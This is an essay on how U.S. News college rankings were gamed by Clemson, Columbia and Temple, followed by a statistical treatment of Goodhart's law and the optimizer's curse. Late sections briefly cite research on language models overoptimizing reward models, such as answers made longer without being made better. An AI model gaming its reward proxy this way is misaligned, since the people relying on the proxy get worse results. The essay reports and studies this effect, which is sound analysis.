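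Simple correlations between pay and prestige cannot show that rankings changed pay. The Scientist's *Scientists' salaries and academic prestige* compared full professors' pay in 2004–05 with the U.S. News reputation score at 14 universities. The correlation was nearly perfect, at 0.96. After an adjustment for living costs it fell to 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Prestigious universities in this group paid more mainly because they were in expensive places, and U.S. News adjusts pay for living costs before it awards points.

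Wealth also complicates the evidence. *The cost of excellence* (2005) found that, among top national universities, endowment was positively related to almost every measure in the ranking. A rich university can afford both to pay professors more and to improve its rank, so pay and rank would rise together even if the rankings had no influence.

### Professors' pay since the 1980s

Faculty salaries grew more slowly after the rankings became prominent. We might expect faster growth if colleges all over the country had been bidding up pay for the sake of rank. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) surveys colleges every year and publishes the yearly change in average full-time pay after inflation. In AAUP (2026), the change averages about 2.2 per cent a year from 1981–82 to 1987–88, when salaries were recovering from the inflation of the 1970s, and about 0.75 per cent a year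 over the next twenty years. These averages are rough because the set of reporting colleges changes from year to year.

Average full-time faculty salaries in the fall of 2025 were worth about 5.8 per cent less after inflation than in 2008 and 9.5 per cent less than in 2019, according to AAUP's *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026). These figures imply that real pay rose by only about 4 per cent between 2008 and 2019. In the latest year, average pay rose faster than inflation at 41 per cent of colleges.

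This does not rule out a race. Competition for rank may have kept salaries from falling further, and a national average includes hundreds of colleges that have no chance of a high rank. The race could be confined to rich private universities. In 2025–26, full professors earned an average of $237,467 at independent private universities with doctoral programmes and $168,759 at public ones. AAUP's *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2007–08* (2008) already called the widening gap between the sectors a continuing concern. A race among rich private universities would widen the gap, but so would tight state budgets. In the latest year the gap narrowed slightly, because public colleges gave larger raises.

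Colleges have also saved money by employing lower-paid teachers. The National Education Association's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026) reports that financial stress has led many colleges to freeze hiring, cut tenure-track posts or rely more on contingent faculty, who work on short or insecure contracts. Nearly 87 per cent of the colleges in the AAUP survey hire at least some part-time teachers by the course. In 2024–25 they paid an average of $4,093 for a standard course. Someone who taught eight courses a year at that rate would earn about $33,000, compared with an average full-time salary of about $120,000.

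U.S. News gives points for the share of faculty who work full-time, so a college that cared only about rank would have some reason to avoid relying on part-time teachers. But in the 2001 edition that share counted for 1 per cent of the score and faculty pay for 7 per cent, so the formula encouraged high salaries much more than it discouraged part-time teaching.

### Other reasons for rising costs

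College costs can rise even when colleges don't compete for rank. A seminar for fifteen students needs about as many hours of a professor's time as it did fifty years ago. Factories make more goods per hour of work than they did then, so they can raise wages without raising prices. Colleges must roughly match the wages that educated people could earn elsewhere, so the cost of a seminar rises relative to the cost of a car. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

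The market explanation predicts that faculty pay will follow pay outside universities, and in some respects it has. *Faculty Deployment in Research Universities* describes dramatic pay increases for economists and modest ones in many humanities fields, at a time when the rewards for education were rising throughout the economy. The ranking cannot explain that difference, because U.S. News scores average pay, and a dollar for a historian raises a college's score as much as a dollar for an economist. The outside market helps explain it, since economists can more easily leave for a bank.

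Cost disease and a pay race explain little of the recent growth in spending. Zhou (2021) reports that real spending per student rose by 24.6 per cent at public institutions and 16.4 per cent at private nonprofit ones between 2009–10 and 2018–19. Full-time salaries rose by only a few per cent over about the same period. Falling enrolment explains part of the increase in spending per student, because fixed costs such as heating are spread over fewer students. The AAUP partly blames weak salaries on spending outside instruction and on long-term debt. Higher Ed Dive reports that this debt was $388 billion in 2022, up 31 per cent since 2011 after inflation.

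Bowen's theory that colleges spend everything they can raise is harder to separate from the effect of rankings, because rankings can affect spending even if the theory is right. They could do so by bringing in more revenue, as they seem to have done with state funding, or by changing what colleges buy.

Ehrenberg saw the draft plan and criticises the formula for encouraging raises that the market does not call for, but he thinks colleges blame U.S. News for too much. He regards the rankings more as a symptom of growing competition than as its cause, and he points out that they don't stop colleges from cooperating. Fifteen southern colleges, most with no more than three or four classicists, formed a joint classics department so that a professor could teach students on several campuses at once by video or online. Columbia, Yale and the New York Public Library planned a shared store for rarely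 used books, which would let them give away duplicates. Neither project would lower a college's score if the college spent the savings on its students, but it would lose points for spending less if it used them to cut tuition. Antitrust law probably prevents similar cooperation on pay.

The formula plainly rewarded higher pay, but the evidence that colleges competed to raise it is much weaker. There is fair evidence that rankings raised spending, particularly on instruction. The inference that they also raised salaries rests on one abandoned draft and on the fact that salaries make up much of what colleges spend on teaching. If colleges did compete on pay, it was probably the richer private ones, and mostly before 2008. The AAUP publishes salaries for individual colleges, so researchers could test this directly by comparing pay at colleges that narrowly gained a numerical rank in 1995 or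 2003 with pay at those that narrowly missed one.

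## Cheaper ways for a college to raise its rank

The University of Rochester would have had to pay each professor $6,500 more a year to rise one place through faculty pay alone. Other parts of the score cost much less to raise. In the 2001 edition, the share of alumni who gave money to their college counted for 5 per cent of the score, compared with 7 per cent for faculty pay. A college with 50,000 graduates could raise that share by one percentage point if 500 more of them each gave $5.

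Colleges have tried to raise their rank by methods ranging from better teaching to fraud. Some methods improve both education and the score. Others raise the score without changing education, or make the score a worse guide to which colleges are better, and a few probably leave students worse off.

### What Clemson improved

Clemson University in South Carolina tried most of the methods short of fraud. Its president, James Barker, wanted it among the top 20 public research universities, and between 2001 and 2008 it rose from 38th to 22nd. In June 2009 Catherine Watt, who had run the university's data office until 2006, described the campaign to a conference of data analysts. Inside Higher Ed quoted her as saying that Clemson tried to affect "every possible indicator to the greatest extent possible". The university called the reported remarks "outrageous". According to Pope's *Clemson official*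 (2009), Watt then said that the coverage had missed her point and that she regretted any suggestion of illegal activity. But she corrected few of the reported details, and published figures support some of them.

Part of the campaign looks like ordinary improvement. The share of freshmen who returned for a second year rose from 82 to 89 per cent, the graduation rate rose from 72 to 78 per cent, and the number of students per teacher fell from 16 to 14. Watt said many of the changes had helped students. If so, the target worked here, because the goal improved along with the proxy.

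But Clemson had also almost stopped admitting full-time freshmen from outside the top third of their high school classes. Strong students are more likely to graduate wherever they go, so some of the gain may have come from admitting stronger students rather than from better teaching. The applicants Clemson now turned away had to enrol elsewhere, where they probably lowered the graduation rate. A college can also raise its graduation rate by making its degrees easier, as Ehrenberg points out, but its graduates then learn less.

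Even a real improvement can hurt students if the college achieves it by neglecting something the formula leaves out. Faculty pay is an example. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) reports that the 2022 edition of U.S. News counted only the average pay of tenured and tenure-track professors. Suppose a college has 100 such professors earning $120,000 on average, and ten who earn $90,000 each retire. If the college replaces them with lecturers on $60,000, it saves $300,000 a year, and the average that U.S. News counts rises by about $3,300, although nobody has had a raise. That is about half the increase Rochester needed to rise one place.

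Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, describes this incentive but offers no evidence that any college acted on it. Colleges short of money would hire low-paid lecturers even without rankings. If they give those lecturers heavier teaching loads and less secure jobs, the pay score could rise while teaching gets worse.

### Early decision

A college can look more selective without attracting more applicants by using early decision, in which a student applies to one college by early November and promises to enrol if admitted. Almost every early offer therefore fills a place, whereas a college that makes ordinary offers must admit far more students than it has room for. Early decision thus lowers the acceptance rate and raises the yield, which together made up just under 4 per cent of the score in the 2001 formula.

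Ehrenberg gives the example of a college that has 10,000 applicants and wants a class of 2,000. Half of the students it admits go elsewhere, so it admits 4,000, which gives it an acceptance rate of 40 per cent and a yield of 50 per cent. The college then introduces early decision, and 2,000 of the same 10,000 students apply early. It accepts 1,000 of them, and all of them enrol. It needs another 1,000 students from the regular round, where half still say no, so it admits 2,000 there. It has now admitted 3,000 students, so its acceptance rate has fallen to 30 per cent and its yield has risen to 67 per cent, with the same number of applicants and the same class size.

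The example keeps the yield in the regular round at 50 per cent. In practice it would probably fall, because students who apply early tend to be those who most want to come. The table shows how much this matters by varying the share of the 1,000 early students who would have enrolled without a binding promise, assuming the college would have admitted them all anyway.

| | Students admitted | Acceptance rate | Yield |
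|---|---|---|---|
| No early decision | 4,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Early decision, half would have come anyway | 3,000 | 30% | 67% |
| Early decision, three-quarters would have come anyway | 3,400 | 34% | 59% |
| Early decision, all would have come anyway | 4,000 | 40% | 50% |

Ehrenberg's figures are in the second row. In the last row the college gains nothing, because the students who promised to come were already certain to. Any improvement comes only from students who might have gone elsewhere and give up that option.

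Some students are glad to commit early, because they know where they want to go and are spared months of waiting. It is harder for students who need financial aid, because they cannot compare offers from several colleges. Ehrenberg cites evidence from 14 selective private colleges that early applicants come from better-off families and need less aid, which gives a college a financial reason to favour them regardless of the effect on its rank. He also expects early admission to reinforce itself. As colleges fill more places early, students who wait have a worse chance, so more of them commit before they know what they want to study.

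Early decision raises the proxy without any change in teaching. It also makes acceptance rates a worse guide to how much students want a college, because a college that fills half its class early will look more popular than an equally attractive one that doesn't. The effect of early decision on education is less clear, since students admitted to their first choice may well be more committed to it.

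Ehrenberg also heard of cruder methods. The president of a leading public university told him that anxious trustees might force it to solicit applications from students with little chance of getting in, just to reject them. Another president described a strong applicant whom a public university had turned down. An admissions officer there then wrote that the university would admit him after all if he promised to come. That story reached Ehrenberg third-hand, through the applicant's father. U.S. News has since removed acceptance rates and yield from the formula.

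### Classes of 19

The 2001 formula gave 6 per cent of the score to the share of classes with fewer than 20 students and 2 per cent to having few classes of 50 or more. A class of 20 therefore counted for less than a class of 19, and a class of 70 counted the same as a class of 55.

Watt said that Clemson accordingly tried to bring sections of 20 or 25 students down to 18 or 19 but would let a class of 55 grow to 70. Pope reports that the share of Clemson's classes with fewer than 20 students rose from 22 per cent in the 2004 edition to 48 per cent in the one published in 2008.

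Students kept out of a capped class may end up in a larger one. Suppose a department has three classes of 25 and one lecture of 55. If it caps the three classes at 19 and moves the other 18 students into the lecture, the lecture grows to 73. The measure improves, because the share of classes under 20 rises from zero to three-quarters while the share of 50 or more stays at a quarter. But the average student's class grows from about 38 students to about 49.

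It is unclear whether this happened at Clemson as a whole. The university had more teachers per student than before, so the average class may have shrunk even as the lectures got larger.

By 2022 U.S. News was using five class-size bands, which made cutting a class from 20 students to 19 less valuable, but the band for the largest classes still had no upper limit. Thaddeus suggests using the class size at which half of all enrolments are in smaller classes and half in larger ones, which would be harder to manipulate. At Columbia this figure was about 40, even though well over half of the classes had fewer than 20 students.

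### Small gifts and low votes

U.S. News treated alumni giving as a sign that graduates were satisfied with their education. Clemson encouraged as many graduates as possible to give at least $5, and hired a firm to find those it had lost touch with. A $5 gift made this way probably reflects the fund-raising office's work more than the quality of the teaching. This does students little harm, but it makes the measure less useful for comparing colleges, unless they all run equally good campaigns.

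The reputation survey seems even more tempting to manipulate, because it made up 25 per cent of the score and a college can give a rival a low mark without spending anything. Watt told the conference that Clemson's officials rated every other university below average. Documents that Clemson then released did not fully support this, since its officials had voted differently from one another. But Barker had given the top mark only to Clemson and the bottom mark to half the universities on the list, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools* (2009). Clemson ranked 61st among national universities at the time. Barker said he believed in his ratings.

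One voter can hardly move the result. If 200 people rate a university and one of them gives it a 1 instead of a 4, its average falls by 0.015 on the five-point scale. U.S. News also discards some of the highest and lowest marks. If every president marked universities down in this way, all the averages would fall together and the order would barely change, much as happens when every college raises pay. The survey would lose information only if many presidents voted strategically while others voted honestly.

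### Students outside the count

A college can also raise an average by leaving people out of it. Some colleges stopped requiring applicants to submit SAT scores. Students with low scores then withheld them, so the average these colleges reported to U.S. News went up. More students with low scores also applied, which lowered the acceptance rate. Ehrenberg notes that several colleges made the change when they were known to be unhappy with their rank. All of them gave other reasons, such as fairness to poorer applicants, and he does not say that they were wrong. But their averages no longer described the whole class, which made them a poor basis for comparison with colleges that still required the test.

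He also pointed out that U.S. News looked only at the high school records of freshmen who enrolled in the fall. A college could therefore grow without lowering its averages by admitting weaker students as transfers or as freshmen starting in January.

Twenty years later, more than 30 per cent of Columbia's new undergraduates were transfer students, which Thaddeus says was the largest share at any leading private research university. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 85 per cent of transfers graduated within six years, compared with 96 per cent of non-transfers. U.S. News left transfers out of its graduation rates, which made up 22.6 per cent of the 2022 score. Including them would have lowered Columbia's graduation rate to 92 per cent and its rank on that measure from 6th to 26th.

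Columbia followed the rules here, and its figures were correct. Most of its transfer students were in a division that gave less generous financial aid, and Thaddeus suspects that the university could neglect them because they did not affect its rank. He admits that this is hard to prove. The ranking overstated how well Columbia's students fared, and if he is right, it also gave the university a reason to treat some of them worse.

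### Looking for favourable figures

Colleges have some choice in how they define the numbers they report. Watt said that Clemson calculated its finances under several definitions to see which looked best. The faculty pay it reported rose by about $20,000. Part of the increase came from real raises, largely paid for by higher tuition. The rest came from including benefits, which U.S. News had always required but Clemson had left out. (Clemson denied that it reported pay differently to U.S. News.) Each dollar of benefits it added earned as many points as a dollar of new salary but cost the university nothing extra.

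Correcting a mistake is legitimate, but colleges don't look equally hard for all mistakes. Ehrenberg writes that nearly every college checks its data each year for adjustments that would help its rank, while few check for errors that already do. If a college has made ten honest errors of equal size, five in its favour and five against, they cancel out. If it then finds and corrects only the five that hurt it, each correction is accurate, but its figures as a whole make it look better than it is. The ranking then favours colleges with more diligent data offices, even though the education has not changed.

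### Columbia's climb to second place

Columbia first appeared in the ranking in 1988, in 18th place. In the 2022 edition it tied for second with Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, behind only Princeton. Thaddeus wondered how it had risen so far, and in February 2022 he published a comparison of the figures Columbia had sent to U.S. News with information it had released elsewhere.

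| Measure | Weight | Columbia told U.S. News | Thaddeus found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 8%, with other class sizes | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |

To check Columbia's class sizes, Thaddeus compiled a list of more than 4,700 classes from the university's public directory. The directory did not show which graduate courses had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the figure twice, once without any graduate courses and once with all of them. The true figure was probably between the two results. He estimated that 10.6 to 12.4 per cent of classes had 50 or more students, while Columbia had reported 8.9 per cent.

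The error about degrees was easier to show. Columbia College's own bulletin listed 66 full-time teachers without the highest degree in their field. One of them was Orhan Pamuk, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Trying to actually reach 100 per cent would have given a university a reason not to hire him.

Columbia told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time teachers outside medicine, but told the federal government that it had 1,662. Thaddeus could not explain the gap. The student-faculty ratio is less clear. Columbia seems to have left out graduate students whom the guidelines say to include, but every other university in the top ten apparently did the same. Less prestigious universities that followed the guidelines looked worse as a result.

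Columbia reported to the government that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, and U.S. News used the government's data. This was over $100,000 per student, and more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. The salaries of full-time professors outside medicine came to only $289 million.

Thaddeus found a likely explanation in the university's financial statements for the same year. The statements and the university's report to the government both show total spending of $5.04 billion, but they divide it differently. The statements list about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, and $1.2 billion for patient care by the university's doctors. The report to the government has no line for patient care, and its figure for instruction is over a billion dollars higher. The university had evidently counted much of the cost of treating patients as instruction. Thaddeus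 cannot say exactly how much, because the two documents also treat costs such as buildings and interest differently.

U.S. News counted spending on instruction in full, but multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates, which was about a third at Columbia. A dollar Columbia labelled as instruction therefore counted about three times as much as a dollar it labelled as research. Columbia ranked 9th for financial resources, ahead of Princeton at 13th, although Princeton had more than eight times as much endowment per student.

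Columbia had some reason to count patient care as instruction. Medical students learn by watching doctors treat patients, and the government's category for hospital spending did not clearly apply, because Columbia does not own the hospitals where its doctors work. But its doctors handled about 2.3 million patient visits in a year when they taught 647 medical students. That is more than 3,500 visits per student, and few of those visits can have been used for teaching. New York University, which also has a large medical centre, left patient care out of its figure for instruction.

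*Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* (2022) announced in June that Columbia was reviewing its data and would send the magazine nothing that year. U.S. News withdrew Columbia's rank in July. In September, Columbia admitted in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees. Its new figures were 57 per cent for classes with fewer than 20 students and 95.3 per cent for faculty degrees. The class-size figure is lower than even Thaddeus's lowest estimate, but it covers a later semester, and he had found that classes were growing. Columbia did not concede his points about part-time faculty or spending in that statement.

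A few days later U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th, the place it had held in 1988. The wrong figures may have raised Columbia's rank by more or less than the 16 places it fell, since the magazine had to rank it without the usual data. Columbia's undergraduate schools stopped participating in the ranking for good in June 2023. U.S. News still ranks them, and Fox 5 NY's *These universities in New York and New Jersey rank among top 100* lists Columbia 12th in the 2027 edition.

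Former students sued Columbia, arguing that false data had led them to enrol and let the university overcharge them. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million but denied wrongdoing, Stempel reported for Reuters. The settlement still needed a judge's approval and covered about 22,000 people who studied there between 2016 and 2022. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) puts the payment at about $273 each, after legal fees, if all of them applied.

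The wrong figures left Columbia's class sizes and its teachers' qualifications unchanged, but they made the ranking a worse guide for applicants and lowered the rank of colleges that had reported accurately.

### Fraud at Temple

Nobody has shown that Columbia's errors were deliberate. At Temple University, a jury found that the dean of the business school, Moshe Porat, had conspired to send U.S. News false data. He and two colleagues misstated how many students had taken the standard admissions test, how many studied part-time, and how much work experience students had. U.S. News ranked the school's online MBA first in the country for four years, from 2015 to 2018, and its part-time MBA rose from 53rd to 7th in three years. Enrolment grew and brought in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition. In March 2022 a judge sentenced Porat to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's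 Office, *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*).

The ranking failed as a guide to these two programmes because their positions depended on false figures about their students. The programmes may have been no worse than before, but people chose them over others that might have been a better fit.

### How the job changes

Most people who work on a college's rank do nothing illegal, and many would rather do other work. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 deans, staff members and students at law schools, which U.S. News ranks separately. Admissions staff described pressure to choose applicants whose test scores would raise the school's median, even over applicants they thought more promising. Careers staff said they spent hours tracing graduates to complete the employment figures, when they would once have spent that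 time helping students find work. Interviews cannot show how common this was, and staff may blame the ranking for pressure that comes from elsewhere. But if tracing graduates takes time away from advising, a school's employment rate can rise while its students get less help.

Law schools could also raise their employment rates by counting jobs outside law. A careers office that wanted a high rate might be content with a graduate working in a beauty salon, even if that was a failure by the standard of training lawyers. U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules so that such a job no longer counted the same as one at a law firm, according to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article on Espeland and Sauder's book of the same name. Sauder described "a continual game" in which people at law schools had always found ways around each improvement in the measure, and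 said that the change did not seem to worry them.

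## What selection does to an imperfect measure

Even if every college reported honest figures and none tried to raise its rank, the top-ranked college would probably be worse than its score suggests. A college comes first partly because it is good and partly because the errors in the measure favour it, so anyone who picks the highest score tends to pick a large error too.

### The best of a thousand

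Write a college's score as

M = V + U

Here V is the college's true value, which is the goal, and M is the proxy. U is error, meaning anything that changes the score without changing the goal. If the proxy is faculty pay, the extra pay that goes with a large business school is part of U. Suppose that V and U are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. The expected true value of a college with score M is then rM, where

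r = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(U)).

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, so r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value. If V and U have equal variances, r is one half. V and U are then statistically alike, so someone who knows only their sum should expect each to be half of it.

Suppose V and U each have a standard deviation of 1, and a student picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 colleges. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 4.6. On average, half of that score, about 2.3, is the college's true value, and the other half is luck. The best college has a true value of about 3.2, but it usually doesn't have the highest score.

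A true value of 2.3 is still excellent, since only about one college in 90 does better. The student chose well but should not expect 4.6. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. In the simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

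The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best one then wins on merit more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after finding a mistake in their simulation. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option wins 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, more than double the 0.22 they first reported. At three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

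The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the error is in the forecast and that the decision may still be sound. He agrees with a reader that the winner's curse has a similar structure, in which a firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew about the options beforehand, which lowers high estimates. In the model above, this means multiplying each score by r. If r is the same for every college, this changes the expected values but not the ranking. But some colleges may have noisier scores, perhaps because they are small and a few people can shift their averages. A college that scores 3 with an r of 0.4 has an expected value of 1.2, so it should rank below one that scores 2 with an r of 0.8, whose expected value is 1.6. However, nobody can work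 out r from the scores alone.

### Weaker correlation at the top

When V and U have equal variances, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all colleges. It falls to 0.52 within the top half, 0.38 within the top tenth and 0.30 within the top hundredth, although the measure is the same throughout.

The correlation falls because the top colleges all have similar scores. Within the top 1%, differences in score account for a standard deviation of only about 0.22 in true value. But colleges with the same score still differ in true value by a standard deviation of 0.71, as they do in the middle of the list. A ranking can therefore be a fair guide to the difference between 10th place and 200th but a poor one to that between 3rd and 8th.

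Among famous colleges alone, pay might be barely related to good teaching even if no college knew about the ranking. A researcher who studied only those colleges could mistake the weak relation for evidence of Goodhart's law and conclude that gaming had ruined the measure. A before-and-after comparison avoids this mistake only if it covers the same range of colleges both times.

When true value and error are both normally distributed, stricter selection on the score always raises the average true value of those selected, although people often state the law as if more optimisation always made things worse. The average is 0.56 in the top half, 1.24 in the top tenth and 1.88 in the top hundredth. Each extra point of score raises expected true value by half a point, so the gap between the two widens as selection gets stricter. Returns also diminish. Searching a million colleges instead of 1,000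 would raise the winner's expected true value only from 2.3 to about 3.4.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, the first of their four variants, and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. It may partly explain why central banks' chosen money relations failed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this variant is merely the error one must expect from an imperfect correlation, and that a law about things going unexpectedly wrong should describe something else. The objection is reasonable, although many people do expect too much of a high correlation.

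In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Suppose that higher pay improves teaching at first, but that the highest-paid professors are research stars with little time for students. Let the teaching score be 8p − p², where p is average pay above $100,000, in units of $10,000. Among colleges that pay between $100,000 and $120,000, the score rises from 0 to 12, which looks like a steady gain of 6 points for every $10,000. A college that extends that line to $180,000 will expect a score of 48, but the formula gives 0.

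In this example a single formula holds throughout, and the mistake is to simplify it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases where the relation itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, which is harder to get right because the change can be sudden.

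The causal variant arises when someone changes the proxy instead of using it to choose. Pay may accompany good teaching only because rich colleges can afford both. If so, a student who picks a college with high pay benefits, because high pay is a sign of wealth. But a college that borrows money to raise pay becomes no richer, and its teaching does not improve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe a similar case for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Longer answers there may be better only because they tend to be more informative, so lengthening an answer need not improve it.

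The result depends on where in the chain of causes someone intervenes. If a donor gave every poor college a large endowment, pay and teaching might both improve. But colleges would then differ less in wealth, so the remaining differences in pay would be a weaker guide to teaching quality. Alumni giving involves a longer chain, in which good teaching makes graduates grateful and gratitude leads them to give. If a college wins their gratitude with a new stadium instead, giving rises but teaching doesn't improve.

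The adversarial variant involves other people with aims of their own, such as the Temple dean who sent in false data. Sometimes they already had those aims, and sometimes the reward created them. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Such people can exploit any of the other three weaknesses, so an error that was harmless while it was random may no longer be random.

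### When large errors are common

The reassuring results for the normal case depend on how rare large errors are. Suppose instead that data-entry errors add 10 points to the scores of ten colleges chosen at random, and the scores of the other 990 are accurate. True values are still normal with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the error is again about 1 and the overall correlation is still 0.71, so judged by correlation the two measures are equally good. The table shows the average true value of the colleges selected.

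| Colleges selected | With normal errors | With ten large slips |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Top 10 per cent | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Top 5 per cent | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| Top 2 per cent | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| Top 1 per cent | 1.88 | 0 |

The measure with slips is the better one for anyone who selects the top 5 per cent or more. But its top ten colleges are simply the ten with slips, and on average they are no better than the rest. Narrowing the choice from 5 per cent to 1 per cent is overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving and starts to fall. (The single highest scorer would be rather good, because it is the best of the ten. That would not help if some slips were far larger than others.)

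Mathematicians describe such differences by the tail of a distribution, the chance of values far from the middle. A tail is heavy if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If colleges need a score of at least 10 to be selected, a college with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, while one with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. The next table shows how many times more likely the better college is to pass at thresholds of 10 and 20.

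| Distribution of errors | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 15,000 | about 300 million |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (chance of exceeding x proportional to x^−2.5) | 1.30 | 1.14 |

With normal errors, the better college's advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises. With exponential errors it stays the same, so raising the threshold beyond some point may bring no further gain. With power-law errors the advantage disappears, because an error large enough to lift one college over the threshold would almost certainly have lifted the other too.

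In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper about training language models, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved what happens at the two extremes if V and U are independent. For light-tailed errors, they assume that the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, its expected value among the selected colleges then rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. The first row of the table shows why. For any level of true value, colleges more than a point above it have an ever greater advantage over colleges below it, and eventually make up nearly the whole selected group.

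For heavy-tailed errors, they assume that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. They also assume that the tail of V is much lighter than the tail of U, by more than a factor of the threshold itself. The expected V of those selected then returns to the average of the whole group. The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges:

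- Very low values of V are too rare to matter, and they would need even larger errors.
- Across ordinary values of V, the chance of a sufficiently large error is almost constant, so selection leaves their distribution as it was.
- Moderately high values would need a fairly large error as well, and that combination is much rarer than a single enormous error.
- Values of V high enough to reach the threshold almost unaided are rarer still, because V has the lighter tail.

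Only the ordinary values remain, so very hard selection does no better than choosing at random. As long as V and U are independent, it cannot do worse on average, because a college with a higher true value always has at least as good a chance of passing.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law errors, the average goal among colleges that pass first rises with the threshold and then falls back toward 0.5. For the power law in the table, it is about 0.64 at a threshold of 2 and 0.52 at 10. Among the top scorers, the correlation between goal and score becomes negative. At a threshold of 10, the worst colleges need an error above 10 to pass, and the best need one above 9. Errors above 10 exceed it by 6.7 on average, while errors above 9 exceed it by only 6, so the worst colleges that pass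 have an average score of 16.7 and the best have an average of 16.

If true values also have a heavy tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation at the top approaches 1 when very large true values are more likely than very large errors. In that case, a very high score probably belongs to someone who really is exceptional.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be if errors have heavy tails. A correlation of 0.9 allows one to select about the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This seems too strict as a general rule. In the example with slips, the correlation was 0.71, at which the guide allows no selection at all, yet selecting the top 5 per cent worked well. In one of their own examples, in which both goal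 and error follow power laws, the guide gives a limit of one in 256, but problems start only at about one in four million. The safe limit depends on the shape of the tails, which cannot be determined from the correlation alone.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold rises.

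| Case | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though the correlation at the top falls to zero | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
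| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, with the largest errors where the goal is lowest |

The two papers use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case weak if the correlation at the top is near zero and strong if it is negative. Their power-law example is strong by that definition. It is weak by the later paper's definition because the average goal falls back to 0.5, not to 0.

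Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then at high thresholds each extra point of score adds (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of the goal on average. With equal variances and no covariance, this is the familiar one half. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive result. Without that assumption the result can be negative, but only if c is below −a. In that case the score and the goal are negatively correlated across the whole group, which anyone with data on both could see before selecting. So if goal and error are jointly normal and the score is positively correlated with the goal across the whole group, harder selection never lowers the average goal among those selected.

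Outside the normal case, a measure can correlate well with true value and still rank bad colleges at the top. Suppose the ten slips all occur at colleges with a true value of −2, perhaps because badly run colleges are careless with both teaching and data. The overall correlation is still 0.63, but the ten top-ranked colleges are now among the worst in the country.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case works in a similar way. The goal averages 1 across the whole group, and large errors are more likely when the goal is low. In one version of their model, a threshold of 20 selects about one candidate in 400, and the goal averages about 0.0025 among those selected. They chose the relation between goal and error to produce this effect, so the example shows only that such harm is possible.

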